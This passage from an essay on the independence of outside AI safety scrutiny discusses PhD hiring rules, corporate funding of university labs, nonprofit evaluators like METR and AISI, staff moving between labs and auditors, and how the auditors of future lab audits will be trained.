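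The requirement is less of an obstacle in law, Frazier's subject, because American law schools often appoint professors with a law degree but no PhD. Experienced lawyers can therefore move into universities and examine the labs' contracts or their compliance with new rules. Experienced engineers have no equally well-established route into computer science departments.

### Company money and job offers

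Companies have influence at universities too. In 2026 UCLA launched a $125 million semiconductor hub with Meta and four chip-industry companies, and some of its computer science labs work with Amazon. In the Daily Bruin column *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), the student Amelia Zai urges researchers with such partners to think harder about the harm their work could do. A chip hub doesn't give Meta any say over what a safety researcher at UCLA publishes, but a dean who hopes Meta will renew its support might not welcome a paper that embarrasses the company. Tenure also doesn't protect a professor's students if their stipends depend on Meta.

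Nonprofits have similar problems. METR has traditionally taken no payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it could hardly do its work if every lab denied it access. AISI has public funding and direct contact with ministers, which give it more bargaining power. But its staff are civil servants, and a minister can change the institute's priorities more easily than a tenured professor's.

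AI companies fund some work that helps outsiders. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since it began in early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published research from it. One result is Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for bad behaviour. But the fellows investigate some of Anthropic's highest-priority questions with mentors Anthropic provides, so the programme is not independent scrutiny. A researcher who wanted to show that Anthropic's safety claims were wrong would be better off with another funder.

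The hope of a future job may affect more people than any grant does. Speaking from his old office at MIT, Casper told Tiku that most people on that floor had at least some idea they might one day work for Anthropic. He thinks merely knowing the companies are hiring can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Students may decide against writing certain papers without anyone threatening them.

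A PhD from a leading department can strengthen this temptation, because labs and universities want the same people. But evaluators that don't require a doctorate lose staff to the labs too. Balesni was on Apollo Research's evaluations team when it advertised for colleagues in autumn 2025, and Korbak used to work at AISI. Both later joined OpenAI, which fired them in October 2026. People also move in the other direction. AISI tells applicants that its staff include people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere, but they also have friends at the companies they now examine.

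### Whether more professors would mean more scrutiny

If universities appointed 50 new safety professors without doctorates, those professors would still need a lab's permission to study unreleased models. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt in for six days, and having 50 more qualified researchers in universities would not have made the visit longer. If each of the 50 received the maximum credits from OpenAI's access programme, the total would be $50,000, less than Berkeley would pay one specialist for a year.

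Researchers without doctorates could do more with models and documents that are already public. Compiling the AI Agent Index took patience more than computing power, as does checking whether a company has followed its own safety policy. More people would probably produce more scrutiny of this kind, but many people with doctorates in law, philosophy and the social sciences could also do it, and plenty of them would like an academic post. The doctorate requirement therefore excludes fewer good candidates from this work than from work that depends more on the labs' cooperation.

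Some questions also can't be answered from company data. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT would not show whether an AI agent was about to replace a worker. An economist with employment records might learn more. Universities already have many such economists, nearly all with PhDs.

The requirement matters more for someone who has worked at an AI company and wants to scrutinize it from outside. They would know what the company usually tests but leaves out of its published reports, and could teach students to look for it. METR might hire them within weeks, at a much higher salary than a university would pay. But only a university could offer them tenure, and few would consider doing so for someone without a doctorate. Even one or two such appointments could be valuable, particularly if the new professors were willing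 to give evidence to lawmakers.

If governments force the labs to give outsiders access, the shortage of qualified people will become more serious. The audits in Illinois could be an early example. Students who start a doctorate now will graduate too late for the first audits, so those audits will need people who can already do the work. Audit firms and nonprofits can hire them with or without a PhD. Universities will be more useful for training the auditors of the 2030s, and a professor who has tested models at a frontier lab would be well suited to teach them.
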